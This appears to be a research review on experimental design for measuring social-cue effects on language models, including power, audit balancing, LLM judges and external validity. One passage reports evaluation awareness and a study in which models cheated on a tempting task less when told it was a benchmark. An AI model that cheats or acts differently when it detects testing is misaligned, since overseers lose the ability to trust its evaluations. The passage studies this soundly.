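With the ordinary measure, "both" is 6 points above "neither" under one baseline and equal to it under the other. Changing the baseline adds 3 points to every AMIE, so the gaps between combinations stay the same. The measures differ because the AMIE subtracts effects averaged over all levels, while the ordinary measure subtracts effects at the baseline level only.

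Researchers have to read the AMIEs as a set. In the third column, the cues interact even though the AMIE for "both" is zero, because either cue alone falls 3 points short of its average effect. Like the AMCE, the AMIE depends on the mix of profiles.

Egami and Imai applied the method to Carlson's experiment, in which 547 Ugandans chose between imaginary presidential candidates. Carlson had found that voters favoured candidates from their own ethnic group only if those candidates had a good record. The reanalysis also found a clear interaction between ethnicity and record, which the average effect of ethnicity alone would not show.

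*Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments* (2025) warns against treating a feature of the whole task as one more randomised attribute. Traveller type in the hotel experiment is such a feature, because it was the same for all five hotels in a set. Specifying a traveller who cares about sustainability can't make all five hotels more likely to be chosen, but it can increase the effect of eco-certification on the choice.

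### Four to sixteen times the sample

Interactions are much harder to detect than average effects. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, explains why. Suppose a researcher collects N independent answers, a quarter from each of the four versions, and the answers within each version have a standard deviation of σ. A cue's main effect, meaning its average effect, compares two groups of N/2 answers. The interaction compares four groups of N/4:

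standard error of a main effect = √[σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)] = 2σ/√N

standard error of the interaction = √[4 × σ²/(N/4)] = 4σ/√N

The interaction's standard error is twice the main effect's, and halving a standard error takes four times the sample. An interaction as large as the main effect therefore needs four times as many answers, and an interaction half as large needs sixteen times as many. In the acceptance example, an 80 percent chance of detecting a cue's 13-point average effect takes about 300 answers, while the same chance of detecting the 6-point interaction takes about 5,600.

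A study with an 80 percent chance of detecting a main effect has only a 10 percent chance of detecting an interaction half that size. If it does detect the interaction, the estimate will be more than three times too large on average, because only an exaggerated estimate could reach significance. Large interactions are easier to detect. If a cue adds 40 points in one condition and nothing in the other, the interaction is twice the average effect, and detecting it takes no more data than detecting the average effect.

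These figures assume independent answers, so repeated runs of the same few cases don't count in full.

### Support from other sources

In several experiments, a cue adds less when other sources already support the same answer. Qu and colleagues gave one of six simulated peers a title such as "team leader". When the peers disagreed, the title raised the rate of harmful revisions from 15.6 to 20.6 percent. When all six gave the same wrong answer, the rate rose only from 62.9 to 65.0 percent. The interaction is −2.9 points. The effect was also smaller on the odds scale, as the title multiplied the odds of a harmful revision by 1.4 in a divided group and 1.1 in a unanimous one. All four models showed this pattern, although the difference in odds was slight for Llama and Mistral. The title also had a different role in each group, since it singled out one side of a disagreement in the divided group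 but went to a peer who agreed with everyone else in the unanimous one.

Extra peers also add little once several agree, as the experiments by Hu and Qu and by Rajasekaran and Vasileiou showed.

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, studied disagreement between sources of different kinds. Six models read a workplace chat in which a senior colleague, an outside institution, an analyst and a third party gave conflicting figures, such as the share of customers a company keeps. The model then gave its own estimate. The researchers varied how the analyst presented the figure and how many of the other sources leaned the same way. They measured reliance on the analyst with an index:

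index = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)

If the analyst says 75 percent and the other three average 46 percent, an estimate of 46 percent scores 0, 60.5 percent scores 0.5 and 75 percent scores 1.

When the analyst disagreed with all three other sources, a description of the data and method with plausible statistics raised the index by 0.445 compared with a bare claim. The increase ranged from 0.24 for Qwen3 32B to 0.67 for OLMo 3.1. When most of the other sources agreed with the analyst, the description had little effect.

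Part of that difference comes from the index. If the institution and the third party say 82 and 80 percent while the senior colleague says 45, the other sources average 69, only 6 points below the analyst's 75, compared with 29 when the analyst stood alone. So the model's estimate will probably be close to the analyst's figure however the analyst presents it. Pradhan and Goley acknowledge that the index becomes less sensitive as agreement grows, and they base their main conclusions on comparisons at the same level of agreement. The result fits the pattern in Qu and colleagues' data, but we can't use it to tell how much weaker the description's effect really becomes.

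A comparison that avoids this problem changed only the statistics the analyst reported. In one version, the analyst gave an impossibly narrow 95 percent confidence interval of 74.97 to 75.03 percent from 2,400 accounts. Across the three subjects tested, impossible statistics added about 74 percent as much influence as valid ones. Yet when asked to review the statistics in the claim about customers by itself, every model spotted the narrow interval at least 95 percent of the time.

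The change in task, rather than the presence of other sources, may have suppressed this ability. The models were looking for errors in one case and estimating a number in the other. Pradhan and Goley therefore also told models in the group chat to check each source's statistics. This lowered Claude Opus 4.5's index by 0.24 for impossible statistics and by 0.05 for valid ones, a selective response, although they describe the response to such instructions as "blanket skepticism". Sonnet 4.5's index fell by similar amounts for both, 0.15 for impossible statistics and 0.17 for valid ones.

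Rank had almost no effect in the same experiment. Mentioning the senior colleague's meeting with other partners or the executive team changed the index by 0.000 on average. That wording only hints at rank, and Barkett suggests that models respond mainly to explicit instructions about authority, not to the subtler signals people use to infer status.

### Uncertainty about the answer

Zhu and colleagues found that cues also tend to change more answers when an AI model is unsure. The threshold model predicts this even for a cue of constant strength, so a different design is needed to show that uncertainty changes how much weight the AI model gives to other people's opinions.

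*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) estimated those weights for nine models. Each model made medical, legal and investment decisions using one private clue, such as a symptom, and the decisions of one to three advisers. Within each task, the prompt stated the same accuracy for the clue and every adviser. A weight of 1 means the model updated as Bayes' rule requires. The last two columns, calculated from these figures, start from 50 percent confidence and show the confidence Bayes' rule requires after hearing from one adviser and the confidence the model would have.

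| Task | Accuracy of each source | Weight on private clue | Weight on each adviser | Correct confidence | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 55% | 58% |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 67% | 61% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 70% | 65% |

The models gave advisers too much weight in the legal task, where every source was barely better than chance, and too little in the other two. When the clue and the advice cancelled out, the models followed their own clue 40 percent of the time in the legal task and 61 percent in the investment task. The study interprets this as a shift towards something like social pressure under high uncertainty. But it did not vary whether the model could gain approval by agreeing, and human and AI advisers had nearly the same influence.

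A weight of 1.55 also had only a small effect here. One legal adviser raised confidence to about 58 percent instead of 55, a smaller increase than one adviser produced in either of the other tasks. The models may have adjusted too little for the advisers' stated accuracy, giving too much weight to weak advice and too little to strong advice. That would match the small models that Guo and colleagues tested, but it doesn't explain why the models gave the private clue too little weight in all three tasks.

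Each task had only one level of accuracy, so uncertainty may not be why the models relied more on advisers in the legal task. Something about legal cases or the wording of that prompt could have caused it. Testing all three levels of accuracy in all three tasks would separate these explanations and show whether the result extends beyond this one legal task.

### More reasoning

Many current models let users choose how much they reason before answering. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, tested whether reasoning protects AI agents from attempts to steer their choices. They had 3,600 agents, running on six models, each buy six groceries through the web page of a simulated shop, choosing between two products each time. The shop either displayed the two neutrally or nudged the agent towards one, by preselecting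 it or labelling it as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. Each product received the nudge equally often, so if a nudge had no effect, agents would choose the nudged product 50 percent of the time.

| Nudge | Chosen, no reasoning | Chosen, high reasoning | Interaction in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preselected product | 92% | 86% | −0.63 |
| Satisfaction label | 96% | 98% | +0.59 |

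Reasoning made agents 6 points less likely to accept the preselected product and 2 points more likely to choose the labelled one. The two interactions are about equally large in log-odds. Agents already chose the labelled product so close to 100 percent of the time that reasoning could add few points, but it roughly halved the share of choices that went against the label. The 2-point rise would still hardly matter to a shop.

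The averages also combine models that responded very differently to reasoning. Reasoning cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's acceptance of the preselected product from 84 to 48 percent, eliminating the nudge's effect. It raised GPT-5.4-mini's choice of the labelled product from 91 to 99 percent, but did not raise the larger GPT-5.4's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the labelled product every time with or without reasoning, so the experiment could not detect an increase. Halimeh and colleagues suggest the pattern depends on model size, but they treat this as exploratory.

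They conclude that reasoning redirects outside influence instead of reducing it. But customer satisfaction is useful information for someone choosing groceries, while preselection doesn't reflect anyone's opinion and gives little reason to think a product is better. An agent that relies more on ratings and less on preselection may be using the available information better. Giving agents a label that the shop says it assigned at random would test whether reasoning makes them more susceptible to irrelevant social cues.

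Reasoning has no consistent effect in other studies either. Pradhan and Goley switched it on and off in four models. With reasoning on, the analyst's description had about twice the effect on Qwen3 32B (0.24 compared with 0.11) but slightly less effect on Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.33 compared with 0.35). None of the four became better at discounting impossible statistics. Qu and colleagues found that asking small models to think step by step reduced harmful revisions only when all the peers were wrong.

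### Opposite interactions in two models

An interaction can change direction between models. Lee (2026), in *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict*, asked six models whether a person with a stiff hand or one with ringing ears and trouble hearing should get the only sleeping bag in a disaster. Some prompts described them as a surgeon and a nurse, and some added an official medical report for the person with the stiff hand. Lee was able to test whether the occupations changed the report's effect in five of the models. The interaction was significant in two, positive in one and negative in the other.

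The models sometimes refused to choose, and leaving out those refusals could reverse the sign of the estimated interaction. Suppose a model gives the sleeping bag to the nurse in 100 of 200 runs and to the surgeon in the other 100. Adding a report then turns 50 of the nurse's 100 runs into refusals. The surgeon's share of the remaining decisions rises from 50 to 67 percent, although the surgeon still gets the sleeping bag in 100 runs. Lee therefore kept the refusals in the total.

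Each version ran 200 times per model, but every run concerned the same dispute over a sleeping bag. The occupations may also be relevant to the decision, since a surgeon needs working hands. The experiment is good evidence that a fixed, additive weight for each cue doesn't describe every model, but it gives little reason to expect the same interaction in another scenario.

A second test of fixed weights in the same study is less convincing. A student and a professor each claimed that the other had struck first, and one of them had a bruised face and a medical report. When the student had the report, the models protected the student. When the professor had it, they either protected the professor or treated the two equally. Lee counts this as evidence against fixed weights, but fixed weights could produce the same result. If a model favours the student and a report helps whoever has it, the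 two effects add up when the student has the report and oppose each other when the professor does. Adding versions in which neither person had a report would show whether the report's effect depends on who holds it.

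## How much of a result comes from the way the question is asked?

A cue's measured effect can also depend on the test's format, order, wording or scoring. A change in the result caused by any of these is called an instrument effect. Results varied widely across 2,430 versions of one anchoring experiment, which suggests that instrument effects can be large. The most careful work on separating them from the effect of the cue itself comes from audits of demographic bias, where researchers investigated why early studies contradicted one another. Those audits mostly vary an applicant's name rather than someone's opinion, but a test of a friend's remark can have the same problems.

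### Opposite results from ratings and rankings

In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) suggested that the audits disagreed because they gave models different tasks. Lukk wrote 75 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, modelled on real crowdfunding campaigns, and signed them with names that suggest different races and sexes. Fourteen models rated the priority of single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several appeals side by side, and divided $10,000 among them.

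| Compared with white claimants | Rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 points | No detectable effect |
| Hispanic | +0.06 points | −0.044 positions |
| Asian | +0.05 points | −0.067 positions |

Only Asian claimants show a clear reversal, doing better than white claimants in ratings but worse in rankings. The ranking penalty for Hispanic claimants could be due to chance. All of these effects are small. A loss of 0.067 positions is equivalent to dropping one place once in about every 15 rankings.

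Presentation made a bigger difference when the models divided money. The median model always split the money equally when the appeals in a prompt differed only in names suggesting different races, but it did so in only 2 percent of prompts when the appeals also described different situations. The average gap between white claimants and other groups rose from $36 to $121.

Lukk concludes that comparing identical appeals understates bias. But the dollar averages include only the size of each model's gap, not its direction, so chance alone would make them greater than zero. If the models had no bias and the standard error of each gap were $100, the average gap would still be about $80. Payments vary more when the appeals differ, so some of the increase to $121 may be noise.

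### The same comparison in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Kimi K3, Qwen3.5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each field, they combined 12 base cases with 40 names. The models rated a case from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, or ranked four cases with ties allowed.

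The researchers' main test, which they chose before collecting the data, was whether the effect of a Black name in hiring differed between ratings and rankings. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from −0.15 to 0.17. They also planned 36 comparisons, covering three fields, three formats and four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants). None was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Having the models submit their decisions through a software function instead of text made no detectable difference.

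A small advantage in ratings for Black names is still plausible. Black names raised ratings by 0.047 points in hiring and 0.045 in lending, about half the effect Lukk found, and both intervals exclude zero before the correction. The effect in triage was close to zero. A reversal would also require a ranking penalty, which did not appear in any field.

These results count against the reversal as a general rule, but they don't refute Lukk's findings about aid appeals. The five models were different from Lukk's, and Vohra and Ravikiran note that a reversal might still occur if models had to rank applicants without ties. When they gave Lukk's original appeals to their five models, Black claimants again did better in ratings and Asian claimants again did worse in rankings. But both intervals included zero, so the estimates were too imprecise to confirm or contradict the original effects.

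### Could the test have detected a bias?

A study can fail to find a disparity because none exists or because the study is too weak to detect it. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities of known size to the triage rankings to see which ones their analysis could detect. The table gives the results in standard deviations.

| Planted disparity | Recovered disparity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
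| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis reliably detected disparities of 0.25 or more. Lukk's ranking penalty of 0.067 positions is only about 0.06 standard deviations, so this check suggests the triage rankings could easily have missed an effect of that size.

Equivalence tests provide stronger evidence. An ordinary significance test asks whether an effect differs from zero, while an equivalence test asks whether the data rule out an effect as large as some margin. Vohra and Ravikiran used the sizes of Lukk's effects as their margins, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings. The bound is the largest effect still compatible with the data:

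bound = size of the estimate + 1.645 × standard error

The original 150 sets of hiring applications were too few to rule out an effect of 0.067 positions. The researchers added 600 sets, which gave a combined bound of

0.008 + 1.645 × 0.027 = 0.052 positions

This is below the margin. They disclose that they decided to collect the extra data after seeing the first estimate. The ranking results for lending and triage remain too imprecise to rule out a penalty of the published size.

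The hiring bound also applies to a different group from Lukk's finding. It compares Black applicants with white ones, but Lukk found a ranking penalty for Asian claimants and none for Black claimants. For Asian applicants in hiring, the interval for the difference between formats runs from −0.29 to 0.24 standard deviations, so the study hasn't ruled out the reversal Lukk reported.

### Balancing the applications

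An employer rarely receives four identical applications under four different names. Because such a set looks like a test, Vohra and Ravikiran based all their ranking results on disguised sets, which contained four different applications of varying quality. No single disguised set can show bias, since the best application should win regardless of the name on it. The researchers therefore rotated the names across sets. This simplified example shows how such a rotation works:

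| Set | Best application | Second best | Third best | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | White, listed 1st | Black, listed 2nd | Hispanic, listed 3rd | Asian, listed 4th |
| B | Black, listed 3rd | White, listed 4th | Asian, listed 1st | Hispanic, listed 2nd |
| C | Hispanic, listed 4th | Asian, listed 3rd | White, listed 2nd | Black, listed 1st |
| D | Asian, listed 2nd | Hispanic, listed 1st | Black, listed 4th | White, listed 3rd |

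Across the four sets, each group appears once at every quality level and once in every position, so neither quality nor position can explain a difference between the groups' averages.

The study also included placebo sets, in which all four names suggested the same race and sex and the researchers divided them into made-up groups. Any difference between these groups is a false positive, so the placebo sets indicate how large a difference noise can produce. Lukk's design had no such comparison, so the rise from $36 to $121 is harder to interpret.

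Vohra and Ravikiran rotated the applicants' positions, so they could also measure the effect of list order. Applicants listed first ranked 0.11 positions higher, or one place higher in about every nine rankings. This effect was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect. The difference could be due to chance, so these data don't fully support the researchers' view that the design of an audit matters more than demographic bias.

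A mistake in one of their side experiments shows what happens without this balance. The researchers reworded the rating instructions for some of the hiring applications, but their schedule assigned different applications to the Black and white groups. Under one new wording, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 standard deviations (0.42 points) lower than white ones. Those applications had already differed by about as much under the original wording, averaging 2.96 points with Black names and 3.39 with white names. When the researchers compared the groups on the same applications, the effect of the wording shrank to −0.01 standard deviations.

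The cause was an easily missed problem with the schedule. Suppose a program steps through 12 applications and 40 names in parallel, restarting each list when it reaches the end. Because 12 and 40 are both divisible by 4, the first application is only ever paired with the first name, the fifth, the ninth and so on. If names from one group tend to fall in those positions, that group keeps getting the same applications. The researchers reassigned the names so that every application had the same number from each group, and again found no effect of wording.

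### Does the model notice the test?

Vohra and Ravikiran also had models rank sets of four otherwise identical applications. The models gave all four candidates the same rank every time, whether the applications differed in names suggesting different races or only in a detail such as a hobby. In a new conversation, they showed each model the ranking request it had received and asked what it was for. The models described 89 percent of the sets as fairness or bias tests, both when race varied and when only the detail did.

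The ties therefore don't show that models hide a racial preference when they notice a test. Identical content and an obvious test always occurred together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The instructions also allowed ties, and a tie is the correct answer for four equally good candidates.

The hobby result is relevant to Lukk's interpretation of equal payments. Lukk suggested that models may recognise an audit or have learned to respond carefully to prompts that resemble known bias tests, but acknowledged that equal payments may simply be correct. When appeals differed only in why the person needed money, the median model split the money equally just 3 percent of the time. Lukk took this as a sign that equal splitting is specific to race and sex. But the cause of someone's need, unlike a hobby, is arguably a reason to pay them more or less. The models may just be ignoring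 details that don't matter, although the two studies used different tasks and models.

Disguising the comparison worked, at least according to the models' own descriptions. When they answered freely, they called only 2 percent of the disguised sets fairness tests. When they chose from five possible purposes, including a fairness test, the figure rose to 70 percent. But they also chose that option for 74 percent of the placebo sets, which didn't vary race or sex, so listing it apparently led models to choose it. Even the free answers only show how a model describes a request when asked afterwards, which may differ from how it interpreted the request while ranking.

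The usual paired test shows the model only one version per conversation, so the model is less likely to recognise it as a test. When the models answered freely, they described none of the single applications as fairness tests. An odd cue, such as a remark from a neighbour who admits to not having read the application, could still reveal the test.

Disguising a test may become harder as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing that it was being tested (evaluation awareness) than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's earlier *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions readers to interpret an absence of observed failures alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.

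A model's recognition that it is being tested distorts a result only if it changes the model's behaviour, and developers don't always measure this. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic found evidence of such awareness influencing a choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. But Anthropic said little about how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

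A paired test can measure how much of a result comes from the way the question is asked. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line identifying it as part of a benchmark. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. The result is tentative because it comes from one task and one added line.

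In Bose's experiment, gpt-oss-120B followed a group that unanimously gave a wrong answer only when the prompt named the conformity experiment. So we can't assume that recognizing an experiment always makes a model look better. Recognition could hide or exaggerate the effect of a friend's remark.

### Different signals of the same thing

Vohra and Ravikiran signalled race and sex only through names, so their results may not apply to other signals. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of signal across 14.8 million prompts: a first name, an explicit label such as "Black male", a previous conversation by someone from the group, and a question rewritten in African American Vernacular English. Three models answered questions about health, salaries and the law, for which the user's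 race and sex should not matter.

For each question, the researchers measured how much a signal changed the answer compared with a prompt without one. They then checked whether two signals of the same group changed the answers to the same questions in the same way. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of changes matched perfectly, apart from their overall size. The correlation was 0.99 between names from three different lists, 0.84 between names and explicit labels, and only 0.49 on average between dialect and the other signals.

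The kind of signal mattered more than the group. The effects of the same kind of signal for Black and white users had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.66 for different kinds of signal for the same group. Part of this difference probably arises because names and labels came in an added note about the user, which the baseline prompt lacked, so the measured change includes the effect of adding any note. A baseline prompt with a neutral note would have been better.

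The choice of signal could also reverse the apparent bias. In eight of the nine combinations of model and subject, at least two signals produced statistically clear but opposite results on whether Black or white users did better. An audit with only one signal would have contradicted the majority of signals 32 percent of the time for race and 23 percent for gender. These figures count reversals of any size, and with so many prompts, even a tiny difference can be statistically clear. Names and previous conversations generally produced little or no difference between groups.

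Tonneau and colleagues give two reasons why different signals of race produce different results. First, some signals are much easier to detect. When asked to infer the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99 percent of the time from explicit labels, 9 to 36 percent from names and less than 2 percent from previous conversations. Second, signals change more than the user's apparent race. Dialect, for example, also changes the grammar and vocabulary of the question. OLMo 2 never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet its answers differed more by dialect than those of the other models. The language may have changed its answers without any inference about race.

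Different ways of signaling race and sex sometimes give the same result. In their study of pain treatment, Young and Matthews used both explicit labels and names, and found no reliable difference with either method between patients of different races or sexes.

A friend's reassurance can also take many forms, such as a reported remark, a pasted text message or a sentence in the friend's own dialect. Researchers would need to find similar effects with several of these forms before making claims about reassurance in general.

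### When another model does the scoring

Multiple-choice answers are easy to score, but limiting a model to a few letters can affect a triage result. For open-ended answers, researchers often use another model as a judge. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) found that the cue under study can also influence this judge.

In one experiment, four small models answered questions in one to three sentences, then answered again after reading remarks from six simulated peers. The peers were all correct, all wrong or evenly divided. Judges rated each new answer twice on a scale of 1 to 5, once without seeing the peers' remarks and once with them. Since the answer itself was the same both times, any systematic change in the ratings came from the judge.

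The peers influenced the answers. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, a separate text classifier estimated the average probability that an answer supported the wrong claim. That probability rose from 14 percent with no peers to 33 percent when all the peers were wrong.

Seeing the remarks also changed most judges' ratings, but in different directions. On these questions, Mistral-7B gave the same answers higher ratings when it saw that the peers were correct and lower ratings when it saw that they were wrong. Four judges, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, did the reverse. Qwen2.5-7B's ratings hardly changed.

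Suppose a judge that can't see the peers' remarks gives an average score of 4.0 to answers written after correct remarks and 3.0 to answers written after wrong ones, so the peers appear to make a difference of 1.0 point. A judge like Mistral might give averages of 4.2 and 2.8 when it sees the remarks, which raises the apparent difference to 1.4. A judge that reacts the other way might give 3.8 and 3.2, which lowers it to 0.6. Averaging the two judges would give 1.0 again and hide the fact that seeing the remarks changed both judges' scores.

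Remarks that change a rating can also improve it, since correct remarks can work like an answer key. Giving the four small judges the correct answer more than doubled the gap between their average ratings for answers known to be right and answers known to be wrong. The averages were 3.91 and 2.32 without the correct answer, and 4.90 and 1.60 with it. The small judges also agreed poorly with one another even when they couldn't see any remarks (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.235, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

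Guerra and colleagues recommend reporting what each judge saw, giving each judge's results separately and checking the scale against answers of known quality. If researchers want to know how a remark affects the answers, the judge should rate those answers without seeing the remark. A correct answer from an independent source would give the judge the useful information without the social cue.

### Design choices that prevent these errors

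Researchers can guard against most of these problems when they design the test.

| Design choice | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Use ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings | Treating the result of one format as a general bias |
| Rotate the options through every position | Crediting a cue with the advantage of being listed first |
| Give every base case each version of the cue equally often | Mistaking stronger applications for an effect of the cue |
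| Plant disparities of the size in dispute | Treating an insensitive test as evidence of no bias |
| Set the smallest effect that matters in advance and test for equivalence | Reading "not significant" as "no effect" |
| Include placebo groups | Reading noise as bias |
| Show one version per conversation, or vary the cases within a set | Measuring the response to an obvious test |
| Express the cue in several ways | Mistaking the effect of one sentence or name for the effect of what it represents |
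| Hide the cue from the judge and check the judge on known answers | Mistaking a change in the scoring for a change in the answers |

Researchers should also test the exact model and settings that people will use. In Young and Matthews's study, the same white male patients received the higher opioid dose in 6 to 93 percent of responses, depending on the configuration. The prompt format and the software running the models also varied, so differences between the models may not account for the whole range.

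Language models make a thorough design practical. Testing 200 cases in three formats, with four wordings of a remark, a matching control for each wording and five runs of every version, would take 200 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 5 = 24,000 answers, fewer than the number of requests Vohra and Ravikiran sent.

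## Do the results predict behaviour in real use?

External validity is the extent to which an experimental result holds outside the experiment. A social cue might have a different effect in other cases, in other input or output formats, or on other versions of the model. Its effect might also differ in real use, because users write their own messages and decide what to do with the answer.

### Swiss votes on citizenship

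Researchers who study people can seldom check an experiment against real choices, because they rarely know what information people had when they chose. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, found an exception. Until 2003, voters in some Swiss municipalities decided individual immigrants' citizenship applications in secret-ballot referendums. Before voting, they received a leaflet that described each applicant's origin, sex, age, education, language skills and integration.

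In 2014, the researchers asked 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities to judge imaginary applicants with the same attributes. Each respondent saw either short paragraphs (vignettes) or tables (the conjoint format) describing one or two applicants at a time. Most could accept or reject every applicant, but one group had to choose one of two, as did a separate sample of university students and staff.

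The table compares the effects of the attributes in each design with their effects in the real votes. The last column shows how many respondents accepted every applicant they saw.

| Design | Average error | Largest error | Accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants, table | 2 points | 9 points | 56% |
| Two applicants, paragraphs | 3 points | 15 points | 63% |
| One applicant, paragraph | 4 points | 17 points | 72% |
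| One applicant, table | 5 points | 19 points | 70% |
| Two applicants, table, forced choice | 4 points | 21 points | – |
| Same forced choice, university sample | 7 points | 28 points | – |

In the real votes, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. The best design reproduced this penalty almost exactly. The single-paragraph design looked most like the real leaflet but showed no clear penalty, probably because many respondents accepted everyone without much thought. The university sample showed no penalty either.

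The surveys were much worse at predicting the overall rejection rate. The best design implied that voters would reject 21 percent of the real applicants, but they actually rejected 37 percent. An experiment can therefore measure the effect of an attribute accurately and still be wrong about how often a decision is made overall.

The explanation for the weak single-applicant designs, that people rushed through the survey, may not apply to language models, because they don't rush. The university sample's failure has a clearer parallel in testing one model and deploying another.

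None of the experiments on models discussed so far compares a cue's measured effect with its effect on the same model's answers to real users, so none has a benchmark like the Swiss votes. According to the published *Peer Review File*, the journal's editors asked Ramaswamy and colleagues for data on actual use of ChatGPT Health, and the researchers replied that none were available.

A company with permission to use its records could create such a benchmark by taking real messages, adding or removing the friend's reassurance, and running the model again. This would be a paired test with real base cases, which nobody could run with the Swiss voters. Comparing real conversations with and without the reassurance wouldn't be enough, because friends are probably more reassuring when the symptoms are mild, so the conversations would differ in other ways.

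### The mix of cases

An effect measured on one mix of cases may not hold for another. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022) found in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* that 88 percent of the political science conjoint studies they reviewed gave every level of an attribute the same chance of appearing. Real candidates don't have their policies and backgrounds assigned at random, so these experiments include many combinations that rarely occur.

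One reanalysis used an experiment in which 1,583 people chose between imaginary candidates for Congress or the presidency. When every level of each attribute was equally likely, being a woman lowered a congressional candidate's chance of being chosen by only 0.09 percentage points. When the researchers matched the other attributes to those of real members of Congress, being a woman lowered the chance by 1.98 points with Republican members' attributes and raised it by 5.69 points with Democratic members' attributes.

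For presidential candidates, the realistic mixes made little difference. A change in the mix matters only if the attribute's effect depends on the other attributes, and gender interacted very little with them in presidential contests. Ignoring interactions among three or more attributes and between the two competing candidates, the rule is

change in AMCE = sum of (interaction with each level × change in that level's share)

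Half of the triage cases in the ChatGPT Health experiment were borderline, which the researchers told reviewers was a coincidence. Suppose a friend's remark shifts 10 percent of borderline answers and no clear ones. Its average effect in the experiment would be 5 percentage points. If only a tenth of real questions were borderline, its average effect in real use would be 1 percentage point.

Researchers can make this correction after an experiment, but they lose precision. With 100 borderline and 100 clear cases, matching the real mix would mean giving each borderline case a weight of 0.2 and each clear case a weight of 1.8. The effective sample size is

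(sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights = 200² / 328 ≈ 122

The 200 cases would then give about as much precision as 122 equally weighted ones. De la Cuesta and colleagues therefore recommend using the real mix from the start when researchers know it.

### The triage cases in four formats

The ChatGPT Health study led to a dispute about its prompt format. The model had to choose a letter from A to D, using only the information in the message, even if it would normally ask a question first. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested how much these requirements affected the results.

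Their first study used 17 scenarios of their own. On one asthma case, they ran five models 25 times with answers limited to a letter and 25 times with answers in the model's own words. When limited to a letter, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in 16, 24 and 0 percent of runs, respectively. In their own words, all three recommended it every time. The other two models, both Claude, recommended it every time in both formats. Across all 17 scenarios, a more natural format raised average accuracy from 63.6 to 70.1 percent.

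In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers relied on this study alone and argued that natural interaction improves a model's triage performance. In the current version, they say this isn't true in general, because a second study found the opposite. For that study, they tested six models on the original 60 cases in four formats. A physician checked whether the patient-style rewrites kept the same facts and urgency, and the researchers replaced eight that didn't.

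| Patient's message | Model's answer | Accuracy, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style rewrite | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style rewrite | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Models were 3.1 points less accurate on free text with patient-style wording than on the original prompt. The evidence for this difference is weaker than its p-value of 0.02 suggests, because the test treated 360 combinations of model and case as independent when they came from only 60 cases, written in 30 pairs.

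The emergency results changed far more. The same patient-style messages led to under-triage in 50 percent of free-text answers and 21 percent of answers restricted to a single letter. But every free-text answer that counted as under-triage advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, usually the same day. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models usually told patients to check their glucose and ketones immediately, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. When GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two of the six models tested, had to reduce this advice to a single letter, they usually chose C, the second most urgent level.

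Some of the gap therefore comes from the scoring. We can't tell how much from this experiment, because the models wrote a new answer for each format and their actual advice may have changed too. Scoring the same free-text answer in several ways would be a better comparison.

The asthma cases also show that the effect of format depends on the case. Free text produced perfect results on the first study's asthma case, but the models did badly in every format on the original study's asthma case without test results. Only 4 of 12 responses recommended emergency care with the original prompt, and none did with patient-style wording and free text. The physician who reviewed some of the answers didn't think the emergency department was the only defensible choice for that patient, so the failure may partly reflect a disputed standard.

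These results are little help in judging the effect of the friend's remark, because the second study used only the version of each case with no remark and no obstacle to care. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself, which wasn't available in their region.

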